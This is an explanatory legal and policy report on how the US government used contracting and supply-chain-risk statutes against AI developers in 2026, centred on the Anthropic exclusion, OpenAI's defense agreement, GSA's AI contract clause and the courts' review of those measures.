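# Government contracting power over AI developers: fast executive action and review by the courts

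## What power does a government gain over an AI developer by being its customer?

Some government agencies pay an AI developer directly for access to its model, while others get the model inside a product that a contractor has built around it. Either way, the purchase gives officials a power over the developer that they would not have as lawmakers. If they dislike how a company behaves, they can press for a law that binds the whole industry, or they can change what they buy, from whom, and on what conditions.

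In 2026, the US government's use of its purchasing power against an AI developer led to a court fight. The Department of War (the Department of Defense's name for itself since September 2025) wanted to use the models of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, for every lawful purpose. Anthropic would not permit their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In March the department declared the company a supply chain risk, a legal label for suppliers whose products somebody might tamper with, and shut it out of defense work. A federal court in California struck down one legal basis for that exclusion in August. In September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld another, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear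 the case. The dispute matters to other companies too, because it raises the question of how much officials must show, to whom and when, if they say a risk is urgent.

### The four levers of a buyer

A government that buys AI can award a contract, set its terms, end it, or exclude the supplier from other work as well.

Awarding contracts is the mildest of these powers. In July 2025 the Department of War gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A developer that wants such money has a reason to build what the department needs without being ordered to.

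The government has wide freedom to set the terms of its contracts. *Administrative Discretion in the Award of Federal Contracts*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, observed that for many terms the government is under no restraint and may impose the conditions it thinks necessary, whether by statute, executive order or agency regulation. Its examples were a law on contractors' labor standards and a ban on employment discrimination, neither of which has much to do with the quality of the goods. In an AI contract, the terms can settle what the government may do with the model. An any-lawful-use clause lets the government use the model for every purpose the law permits. A usage restriction is a term by which the developer forbids certain uses.

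When the government ends a contract, the developer loses the revenue from that contract but keeps its other customers and may bid again next year. The developer loses more under an exclusion, which is a government decision that bars agencies from buying a supplier's products, or contractors from using them, for specified government work.

Suppose a company sells the Army a program that reads repair records and predicts which trucks will break down. The program passes each record to an AI model, which the company rents from a developer. If the Army decides not to buy that model for its own offices, or cancels a direct contract with the developer, the truck program runs as before. But if the government excludes the developer from its contractors' work, the company has to replace the model and test the predictions again, or give up the contract. It may also have to ask whether its programmers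 can still use the model to write code. The standard federal clause covers anything a contractor uses in performing the contract, according to TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four technology associations filed on Anthropic's side. They complained that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude.

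In the California case, one of Anthropic's partners, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model to serve the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defense agency. More than a hundred business customers wrote to ask what the government's measures meant for them. By its own estimate, Anthropic could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, many times the value of its direct agreement with the department. That estimate assumes the broadest version of the measures, including an order that military contractors not do any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized that order. Even if the true loss would be much smaller, most of the pressure seems to come from other companies' decisions rather than from the government's own spending.

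Excluding a developer also puts pressure on companies outside the dispute. The free-speech group FIRE (2026), writing with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and others in support of Anthropic, argued that the whole business community would take the measure as a warning not to disagree with the government.

There was little dispute that the government could stop buying Anthropic's model. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges in May 2026 that if the model did not meet the government's needs, the government could decline to buy it and leave the company's reputation alone, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The District Court accepted that the department may choose whichever AI vendor it likes, and its March order suspending the exclusion did not require anyone to use Claude.

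The department answered that declining to buy from Anthropic would not address the risk from Anthropic as a subcontractor. That answer is persuasive in the truck example, because if somebody could tamper with the model, the Army would be exposed through the truck program even without its own contract with the developer. Exclusion covers subcontracts as well as direct contracts, which makes it very damaging to a supplier but also useful against a dangerous one. Whether it is justified therefore depends heavily on the evidence of danger.

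### Why contracts move faster than regulation

Before the government could regulate AI developers in general, Congress would have to pass a statute or an agency would have to find the authority in an existing one. The agency would then normally publish a draft rule, invite public comments and respond to them, which can easily take more than a year. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires these steps, exempts matters relating to contracts from them. A separate procurement law requires public comment on purchasing rules that significantly burden contractors, but officials can waive this requirement in urgent circumstances, and it does not apply to terms they negotiate with a single company.

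On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum instructing his department to put an any-lawful-use clause into every contract for AI services. His deadline for Anthropic to accept the clause expired seven weeks later.

The government's contract terms bind only companies that want to sell to it, and a developer with enough other customers can refuse them. Exclusion makes refusing harder because it also affects the developer's dealings with those other customers. Purchasing then starts to have the effect of regulation, without the steps that make regulation slow.

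### The freedom to choose suppliers, and its limits

American courts long left purchasing decisions to the government. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940). Under the Public Contracts Act of 1936, companies selling to the government had to pay at least the prevailing minimum wage in the "locality" where they made the goods. The Secretary of Labor divided the country's steel industry into six localities. Seven producers sued, arguing that their region, which stretched from Maine to Kentucky, was not a locality. Its new minimum wage was about 62 cents an hour, and they had been paying minimums of roughly 53 to 56 cents. An appeals court agreed with the producers and suspended the wage rule for the whole industry, including companies that had never complained.

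The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the government, like any private business, has unrestricted power "to determine those with whom it will deal, and to fix the terms". Congress instructs purchasing officials for the government's benefit, so officials who misread those instructions violate no right of a would-be seller, and the seller has no standing to sue. Black also wrote that courts should not burden purchasing agencies with "the delays necessarily incident to judicial scrutiny". The suspension had lasted more than a year while the Army and Navy needed steel, and officials had meanwhile bought over $65 million worth without the wage terms that Congress wanted.

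Defenders of fast exclusions can draw on both parts of that reasoning, but the case supports them less than its language suggests. Over about six months, the steel companies had received notice of the wage proceeding, two days of hearings, time to file briefs and a further argument before the Assistant Secretary of Labor. The Court refused to let them contest the matter again before judges, but it did not consider a supplier who had never been heard at all. The Secretary also had not excluded anyone, since any producer willing to pay the wage could sell to the government.

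Since 1940 Congress and the courts have narrowed the freedom that Black described. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people injured by an agency's action ask a court to review it, and from 1970 courts let disappointed bidders use it. Competition statutes now require agencies to open most federal purchases to all qualified bidders, with exceptions such as urgent need.

Officials have a regular procedure, called debarment, for barring a company from government work in general. They tell the company their reasons, consider its answer, and then bar it for a fixed period. Without a compelling reason, other contractors may not give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000, except for commercial off-the-shelf items. The District Court cited this limit as a sign that ordinary rules could have handled any danger Anthropic posed as a subcontractor. The exception makes that less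 certain, because a model that a developer sells to everyone in the same form might count as an off-the-shelf item, though lawyers could dispute this for an online service. If it did count, a debarred developer could still supply the model through the truck program.

The Constitution also limits the government when it acts as a buyer. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the First Amendment protects a contractor against losing a contract in retaliation for speech. Umbehr hauled trash for Wabaunsee County, Kansas, in the late 1980s and early 1990s while accusing its commissioners, in letters and newspaper editorials, of mismanaging money and breaking the state's open-meetings law. In 1991 two of the three commissioners voted to end his contract. Under the Court's ruling, a contractor must first show that his speech on a matter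 of public concern motivated the decision. The government can still win by showing that it would have ended the contract anyway, or that its interests as a buyer outweigh the interest in free speech. Judges are to respect the government's reasonable view of its interests.

Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought legislatures were already dealing with the matter. Thousands of pages of procurement rules distinguished small contracts from large ones and urgent purchases from ordinary ones, and he argued that a constitutional ban could not make such distinctions. The majority reasoned that because governments had widely adopted these rules without great trouble, a ban on political retaliation was unlikely to cripple them.

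*Umbehr* leaves two questions open for AI developers. The first is whether a bidder with no existing contract has the same protection. The Court did not decide this, so a young company that loses its first bid over something its founder wrote has an uncertain case. The second is which government actions count as contractual, because the Court deferred only to contractual power. If the county had used its sovereign power against Umbehr as a citizen, it would have had to prove that its action was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is much harder. Declining to buy is plainly a contractual act, but an exclusion that also dictates which suppliers other companies may use is harder to classify. The California court treated the measures against Anthropic, taken together, as sovereign.

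### How a court reviews the decision

When an excluded developer sues, the judge starts with what the officials knew and how they reasoned, not with whether the model is dangerous. The judge normally relies on the administrative record, which is the set of documents the agency considered when it decided, and generally disregards reasons that officials think of afterwards.

Courts usually test that reasoning under arbitrary-and-capricious review. An agency fails the test if it relies on factors that Congress did not mean it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. For example, an agency might exclude a model because the developer could switch it off remotely, even though an engineer's report in the same file explains that the developer has no such access and nobody has written down why the report is wrong. A judge could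 set the exclusion aside without taking a view on the model's safety. If the file held two conflicting reports, and the agency had explained before acting why it trusted the more worrying one, the exclusion would probably stand.

The government also benefits from deference, the weight a court gives to the executive's judgment. Deference is usually greatest in national security, where officials may hold secret information and have to predict what an opponent will do. Even there it has limits. The Supreme Court said in 2010, in a passage that the District Court quoted, that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". It is hard to decide how much deference to give in AI cases, because one decision can combine a forecast about a company's future conduct with a technical claim that an engineer could check quickly.

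A supplier may also object that it was excluded without prior notice. Prior notice means that the agency tells the supplier why it plans to exclude it and hears its reply before the exclusion takes effect. To decide whether the Constitution requires this, courts weigh what the supplier stands to lose, how likely the agency is to make a mistake without hearing from it, and how much the extra procedure would burden the government. Urgency can justify acting before giving notice. For example, officials may freeze a suspected terrorist group's bank accounts before hearing its objections, because the group would move the money if warned.

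A court challenge takes months, and a supplier can lose its customers in weeks, so it can ask for interim relief, an order that suspends the exclusion while the case goes on. Judges consider whether the supplier is likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that a later victory could not repair, and where the balance of hardship and the public interest lie. They can disagree sharply about that balance. On March 26, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures before her. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion that the department had ordered under a second statute. It found that the "equitable balance" favored the government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. The appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect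 of judges managing how the department obtains vital AI technology during a war. They expedited the case and heard argument on May 19, but did not rule on whether the exclusion was lawful until September 25. For the five and a half months after the April refusal, contractors who used Claude had to plan around an exclusion whose legality no court had yet decided.

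## What does the US government demand of AI developers in its contracts?

The exclusion that those contractors had to plan around grew out of a dispute over one contract term, the any-lawful-use clause. Hegseth ordered the clause in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (January 9, 2026), a six-page memorandum that sets out a plan to turn the US military into an "AI-first" force. Most of the plan concerns data, computing power, hiring and pilot projects. The order for the clause is one sentence on the fifth page, which gave the department's acquisition chief 180 days, until July 8, to carry it out.

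Civilian agencies buy AI on different terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from, proposed a similar clause in March 2026 but had dropped it by June.

### The any-lawful-use clause

Commercial customers normally accept a developer's usage restrictions, but under the any-lawful-use clause the military does not. Suppose an analyst wants a model to turn location records, bought from data brokers, into a daily record of where certain people go. If that is lawful, a developer that has signed the clause has no contractual ground to object. If the developer thinks it is unlawful, it can object, but the department's lawyers will already have formed their own view. On a classified project, the developer may never hear about the use.

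Hegseth explained only that the department needs models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A respectable argument for this is that Congress and the courts, not suppliers, should decide what soldiers may do. Its weakness is that legislators have not considered many of the things a new model can do, so "lawful" may cover many uses that nobody chose to permit.

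The memorandum also named two primary criteria for buying models. Developers should be able to get their latest models to military users within 30 days of public release, and the models should do well on benchmarks of "objectivity", which the department's AI office had 90 days to write. Safety was not a primary criterion. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably a model does what people intend. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" and set up a monthly board that could waive any requirement not set by statute.

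In June 2026 the president added a penalty through a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, it directs the Secretary of War and the heads of other national security agencies, as far as the law allows, to have contracts ended with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Officials may use termination for convenience, which allows them to end a contract even if the developer has not breached it.

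### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work on February 27, the day Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes part of the agreement, which lets the department use the model "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI nevertheless named three uses it would not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The first two closely match the limits Anthropic had insisted on. The Intercept (2026) asked how OpenAI could take over the work without running into the same problem.

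Much seems to depend on how the contract is worded. OpenAI's contract ties the limits to rules that already bind the department. The department may not let the model direct autonomous weapons on its own where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so this term has no effect where none of them requires it. The original surveillance term prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but it tied that limit to a list of existing statutes and orders, so the limit stayed roughly where the law had already set it.

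On March 2 the parties added firmer wording. The department may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and it agreed that this rules out "deliberate" tracking of Americans through commercially bought personal data, such as data brokers' records. It also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use the system. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for the military to use the system on information about Americans that it picks up while watching foreigners.

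OpenAI says the department already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal, so the contract only made explicit that "lawful" use does not include it. On that view, OpenAI got its limit in writing without the department giving up any lawful use.

When a contract limit is tied to the law, a change in the law may loosen it. OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today, so later changes would not matter. The published wording supports this only in part. It cites the January 25, 2023 version of the department's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires rigorous testing before deployment, but the sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. The difference could soon matter, because NSPM-11 ordered the Secretary to update that directive within 90 days and review it every year. If a new version required human control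 in fewer cases, OpenAI could argue that the 2023 version still applies, and the department could argue that "Department policy" means the new one.

OpenAI seems to rely more on running the model itself than on the contract. It provides the model only through the cloud, never on devices in the field, and keeps "full discretion" over the safety software around it. That software includes classifiers, programs that check for forbidden uses and can block a request immediately. A contract term can be enforced only after someone notices a breach and complains. OpenAI may therefore be able to stop some uses that its contract allows.

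But a classifier can only infer a request's purpose from its text. A request to find patterns in ten thousand phone records may look the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to people in Ohio. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are to help the government use the model, and they might notice the difference if users bring the project to them.

The company also argues that cloud-only delivery rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need the model on board. This is convincing for a drone that has to fly without a radio link, but less so for software that plans strikes from a data center. One of Hegseth's pilot projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution".

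OpenAI says it could end the contract if the department violated the terms. This is a blunt remedy, because a developer that withdrew its model during a war would invite the charge that the military cannot depend on it. Every developer has known since March 2026 that such a charge may have consequences.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the limits would hold, because neither OpenAI nor the department would release the contract itself when The Intercept asked about the agreement in March. OpenAI said it had asked the department to offer the same terms to all AI companies.

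### The "woke AI" order and the civilian clause

Outside defense, the government's earlier demands concerned the content of a model's answers. President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" requires federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritize accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. That December, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued guidance under the order that required AI contractors to document and disclose more about their models and told agencies to revise their purchasing policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

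GSA tried to turn this into contract language. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" that did not favor "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". It also required contractors to give the government an irrevocable license to use their systems for "any lawful Government purpose", and the systems could not refuse requests because of the developer's discretionary policies. Developers would not have had to retrain their models. Apparently, they could have left in place a reluctance that a model had learned in training, but would have had to remove any filter they had added to block certain requests.

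Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) pointed out that the license would have applied regardless of a developer's commercial terms, and to any agency buying through a GSA-administered contract. The draft let the parties to a particular order agree to revise the license. A developer whose product an agency badly wanted could have negotiated changes this way, but a small developer probably could not have.

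Industry objected, and in June GSA published a much milder version. It narrowed the license to the purposes set out in each contract, replaced a ban on foreign AI with a preference for American systems, and removed the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major complaints, including about the neutrality requirement and the possible exclusion of open-source AI, according to FedScoop (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

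The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its own regulations that it can use before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and instead requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively and indicate uncertainty. It overrides a developer's own policies or terms of service where they conflict, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

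Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that Jessica Tillipman, who leads government procurement law studies at George Washington University, greeted the removal of the phrase with "Hallelujah". Tillipman thought the changes showed how technically and contractually unworkable the requirement had been, although GSA could not drop it entirely while the president's order stood. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said she did not know exactly what those words meant and worried that officials could use them against content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials had a little room to coerce a vendor, but less than in the earlier drafts.

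The clause covers language models that the government buys and that handle its data. If a civilian agency bought the truck-repair program from the earlier example through GSA, the clause would normally cover the model inside it, because the model would read the agency's records. The clause would generally not cover a model that the company's programmers used only internally. In this respect it is much narrower than an exclusion.

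On October 27, a week after the clause took effect, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that federal agencies would get 40 percent off Claude usage, with no minimum purchase. A month earlier, the D.C. Circuit had upheld the Department of War's exclusion of Anthropic.

### Evidence of safety

GSA's clause also requires more evidence than the January memorandum does. The government may run automated tests of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. Contractors have seven days to report a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or makes its answers less truthful, and 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause. The March draft also required them to report any confirmed or suspected security incident within 72 hours, then provide daily updates until they had resolved it.

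Officials learn about problems through these terms, but the March draft set no minimum score for a model. It also let the government keep its benchmarks and methods secret, so a supplier that failed a test might have had no way to show that the test was faulty. The June draft partly addressed this problem. Officials had to give the supplier written notice, enough information to understand the finding, and time to fix the fault before they could end a contract over the neutrality principles and charge the supplier for removing the model.

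The final version of the clause limits the removal costs to a quarter of the value of the affected order. It also lets the government suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft tied suspension to performance problems. That trade seems reasonable if suspensions are short, since an agency can resume using a model. But a long suspension could cost the supplier as much as a termination, without giving it any finding to dispute.

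AI developers have also made promises to the government outside these contracts. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor is to assess the safeguards, and an independent committee of the board will receive the reports, according to Edwards (2026), in *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' EO, Industry Accord*.

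The Accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and to aim for a first board committee review by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

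A company that missed a deadline would not be in breach of a federal contract. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor wanted rules for the profession too, because careful audit firms could otherwise lose business to careless ones. The worry is fair because each developer picks and pays its own auditor.

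The strictest reporting duties apply to ordinary office uses of AI in civilian agencies. For the most dangerous capabilities, the government has settled for commitments it cannot enforce as a customer.

### Making policy by contract

Contracts have advantages as a way of setting rules for AI. They can be changed quickly, as when OpenAI and the department strengthened their surveillance term within a few days of the original deal. The people who negotiate them can also know more about the technology than most legislators. A developer knows what its classifiers can detect, and GSA's definition of protected information about government use closely follows a test that Tillipman proposed at a public session in July. Contracts can also bind companies that never deal with the government directly, because a prime contractor must pass GSA's terms on to subcontractors that handle government data.

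Tillipman is nevertheless among the critics of making policy by contract, who object that the parties negotiate in private, that the terms bind nobody else, and that each new administration can change them.

OpenAI's agreement illustrates the first two objections. The Americans whom its surveillance term protects had no part in writing it, cannot read all of it, and probably could not sue if the department broke it. The term also restricts only what the department does with OpenAI's models. If another developer signed a plain any-lawful-use clause, the department could take the same project to that developer. A statute against such surveillance would bind the military whichever model it used. OpenAI seems to see the appeal of a more public process. In June its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told Fortune (2026) that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions"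 with broad input.

Contract terms have changed even without a change of president. GSA rewrote its clause twice in about seven months. NSPM-11 ordered a new weapons directive and rescinded the national security memorandum on AI that President Biden had signed in October 2024. A developer that builds its safeguards around one set of terms may have to rebuild them for the next. Statutes can change too, but Congress has to vote on them in public.

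The secrecy objection is much weaker against GSA's clause, because GSA took two rounds of written comments and held a public listening session. The clause improved considerably as a result. In June, after the first round, GSA dropped its claim to a license for every lawful purpose. Nvidia argued over the summer that obligations should follow the data rather than the authorship of the model, and the final clause largely takes that approach for subcontractors. Palantir, however, had asked GSA to withdraw the rule altogether.

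This took about seven months from the first draft. That would be far too slow a response to a model that somebody was tampering with, but the any-lawful-use clause was a standard term for future contracts. Hegseth had given his officials 180 days to introduce it, which was enough time to publish a draft and take at least one round of comments.

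## Which laws let the US government shut out a supplier quickly?

The Department of War formally excluded Anthropic four days after a deadline expired, whereas GSA took about seven months to settle a contract clause. The department used two statutes at once, section 4713 of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) and section 3252. The two statutes cover different products, require different steps, and are challenged in different courts, so one exclusion led to two lawsuits.

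### Section 3252

Only the Secretary of War and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force can use Section 3252 (*Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*) to exclude a supplier. The secretary must first consult procurement or other relevant officials. He must then find, in writing, that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security by reducing a supply chain risk, and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also notify the defense committees of Congress, and the intelligence committees if the exclusion concerns an intelligence program. The notice must summarize the risk assessment and explain which less intrusive measures he considered and why he rejected them.

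A milder measure for a model inside a command system might be to refuse new versions until the military has tested them. The secretary can reject this option but must tell the committees why.

Section 3252 sets no minimum time for these steps, so a secretary could complete them in days. It also doesn't require the secretary to warn the supplier or hear its side. The District Court in California thought Congress had left out these requirements because most of the suppliers it had in mind were foreign and had no constitutional right to a hearing. An American company may have that right even though the statute doesn't mention it.

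Until December 2024, the statute also required the under secretary for acquisition and the chief information officer to jointly recommend the exclusion, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. This requirement dated from the original law, as a rule in the Federal Register (2013) shows. Congress then reduced it to consultation with "procurement or other relevant officials". But the department's procurement regulation, the DFARS, still requires the joint recommendation and the intelligence assessment (*Determination and notification*), and an agency must follow its regulations until it changes them.

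The difference matters because the people who buy a product may be in a dispute with its supplier. An intelligence official is more likely to know whether anyone is trying to tamper with the product, and has less at stake in the dispute. The District Court found that the department had not obtained this official's assessment of Anthropic.

Exclusions under Section 3252 cover national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command or weapons, and information technology bought for them. The secretary can drop a bidder that fails a supply chain standard or scores badly on supply chain risk, and can tell a contractor not to use a particular subcontractor. He cannot use the section to bind other agencies or to stop contractors from dealing with the supplier in their other business.

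Government lawyers accepted further limits in the California case. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, they told the court that a contractor could still use Claude, under a general license, to write software for a national security system. The department could forbid this only under some other authority. The truck-repair program from the earlier example would probably fall outside Section 3252, because routine logistics software does not normally count as a national security system.

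Section 3252 contains no review procedure, so a supplier normally sues in a federal district court under the Administrative Procedure Act. The secretary can make this much harder by limiting disclosure of his reasons, but only if he finds that revealing them would be a greater risk to national security than withholding them. His action is then exempt from review in a bid protest before the Government Accountability Office, which hears complaints from losing bidders, "or in any Federal court".

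*Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026), published three days after Hegseth announced the exclusion, sets out several ways around this bar. The bar's wording is ambiguous and may protect only the decision to keep information secret. Courts also still hear constitutional claims unless Congress has clearly ruled them out. Finally, Hegseth would struggle to claim that his reasons must stay secret, because he posted them on social media.

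The last argument fits the Anthropic case well because the government eventually filed the whole administrative record in public. It would not help a supplier whose record contained secrets. That supplier might have only its constitutional claims and no way to argue that the evidence was weak.

### Section 4713 of FASCSA

Section 4713 gives a similar power to the head of every executive agency, including the Secretary of War, but officials normally have to give the supplier a chance to respond first. The process starts when the agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer jointly recommend excluding the supplier because of a significant supply chain risk. The agency must notify the supplier of the recommendation and, as far as security allows, share the information behind it. The supplier then has 30 days to reply with evidence and arguments.

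The agency head decides whether to exclude the supplier after considering its reply and consulting the agency's chief information security officer. The agency head must make the same two findings as under Section 3252, on necessity and on less intrusive measures, and state whether the exclusion covers one purchase or a whole class of them. The agency head must then send Congress the recommendation and an account of the alternatives. Officials must keep the notice to the supplier confidential until the decision. This helps both the government and the supplier, which might otherwise lose customers over an accusation that the agency later drops.

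If an agency head determines that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the agency can exclude the supplier first and hear its response later. The notices to the supplier and to Congress can also wait, though Congress must be told within seven days of the exclusion. The agency still needs the joint recommendation and the written findings, so even an urgent exclusion should rest on a document written beforehand.

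The supplier has no such deadline. The agency must give notice "as soon as practicable" after it has dealt with the urgent interest, consider the reply promptly and change the decision if appropriate. An agency that regarded the danger as continuing could delay these steps for a long time. Section 4713 requires a yearly review of the agency's determinations, but no provision in it makes an urgent exclusion lapse.

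The department told Anthropic on March 4, 2026 that its exclusion under section 4713 took effect immediately, according to Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Only the urgent bypass allows an exclusion to take effect immediately. Anthropic filed its challenge on March 9, ten days before it could read the findings it was contesting. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in its brief that it received the written determination, dated March 3, on March 19.

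Section 4713 covers far more products than Section 3252. It applies to information technology in general, including cloud services, and to anything with such technology embedded in it. It would cover the truck-repair program if the Army's contract contained a clause on supply chain risk. But each agency head can decide only for their own agency, and may not exclude a supplier solely because it is foreign-owned. The power expires at the end of 2033.

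Under section 1327 of the same title of the U.S. Code, a supplier can challenge the exclusion only in the D.C. Circuit, and only within 60 days of being notified. The Government Accountability Office may not hear the challenge either, although ordinary contract disputes can still follow the usual procedures. The court must set aside an exclusion that is arbitrary and capricious, violates the Constitution, or exceeds the agency's statutory power. It must also do so if the exclusion lacks substantial support in the record or if officials broke the required procedures.

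On paper this is a full review, without the secrecy bar in Section 3252. Judges can read classified evidence without showing it to the supplier, so the government can defend its decision and still protect its sources. But the supplier has only one chance to challenge the decision, before an appeals court that works from documents and does not hear witnesses.

### "Adversary" and "any person"

Both statutes use the term "supply chain risk", but they define it differently.

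| | Section 3252 | FASCSA section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What they might do it to | National security systems | Information technology in general |
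| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |

Congress enacted the first version of Section 3252 in a defense bill that it debated in 2010. The Senate committee was worried about "the globalization of the information technology industry", because the military was buying chips and software that had passed through many countries, and someone could have added counterfeit parts or malicious code on the way. The District Court noted that the department's 2012 instructions named foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements" as the likely culprits.

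By 2018 legislators had particular companies in mind, such as the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky and the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. According to Endrias and Rozenshtein, the history of FASCSA is entirely about foreign companies like these that are under an adversary's control. Civilian agencies also needed protection but had no equivalent of the military's power. Senators Claire McCaskill and James Lankford proposed a council to coordinate the agencies and new powers for each of them in *A Bill to Establish a Federal Acquisition Security Council*.

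Neither definition requires the supplier to be the wrongdoer. If a foreign spy secretly altered an American developer's model, that model would be a supply chain risk even under Section 3252. The difference between "adversary" and "any person" matters most when officials think the developer itself is the danger.

In that situation Endrias and Rozenshtein would read Section 3252 narrowly. They argue that Congress would not have given suppliers fewer protections in a statute meant to cover more suppliers, so "adversary" must mean a hostile foreign power or something like it. The argument is good for Section 3252 but much weaker for Section 4713, under which suppliers normally get notice and a chance to reply. The dates also suggest that Congress chose its words deliberately. In August 2018 it wrote Section 3252 permanently into the Code and kept the word "adversary". Four months later it passed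 FASCSA, which uses "any person".

"Manipulate" is also less clearly hostile than "subvert", since a pilot manipulates an aircraft's controls without meaning any harm. The D.C. Circuit's majority read the word in roughly this neutral sense, over a dissent, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic.

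### FASCSA orders across several agencies

FASCSA also authorizes exclusion orders that bind many agencies at once, and removal orders that require agencies to take a product out of systems they already use. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body, studies the supplier and makes a recommendation. The supplier has 30 days to respond. The Secretary of Homeland Security can then issue orders for civilian agencies, the Secretary of War for defense, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies.

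To ban a supplier from the whole government under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence must each issue an order. The supplier can challenge an order in the D.C. Circuit on the same terms as an exclusion under 41 U.S.C. § 4713. President Trump's instruction that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology did not go through this process.

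The Director of National Intelligence issued the first FASCSA order in September 2025, nearly seven years after Congress passed the law. The order excluded Acronis AG, a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties, from intelligence agencies' contracts. When Endrias and Rozenshtein wrote in March 2026, this was the only publicly reported use of either FASCSA or Section 3252. Officials may have used the powers in secret, since both statutes allow classified decisions, but there was no case law on either statute when the department turned to them against Anthropic.

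None of these powers would have let the government stop contractors from using a supplier in their private business. Congress addressed that separately for Huawei and ZTE with a 2018 statute that bars agencies from contracting with companies that use certain equipment from either firm, even if the companies don't use it for government work.

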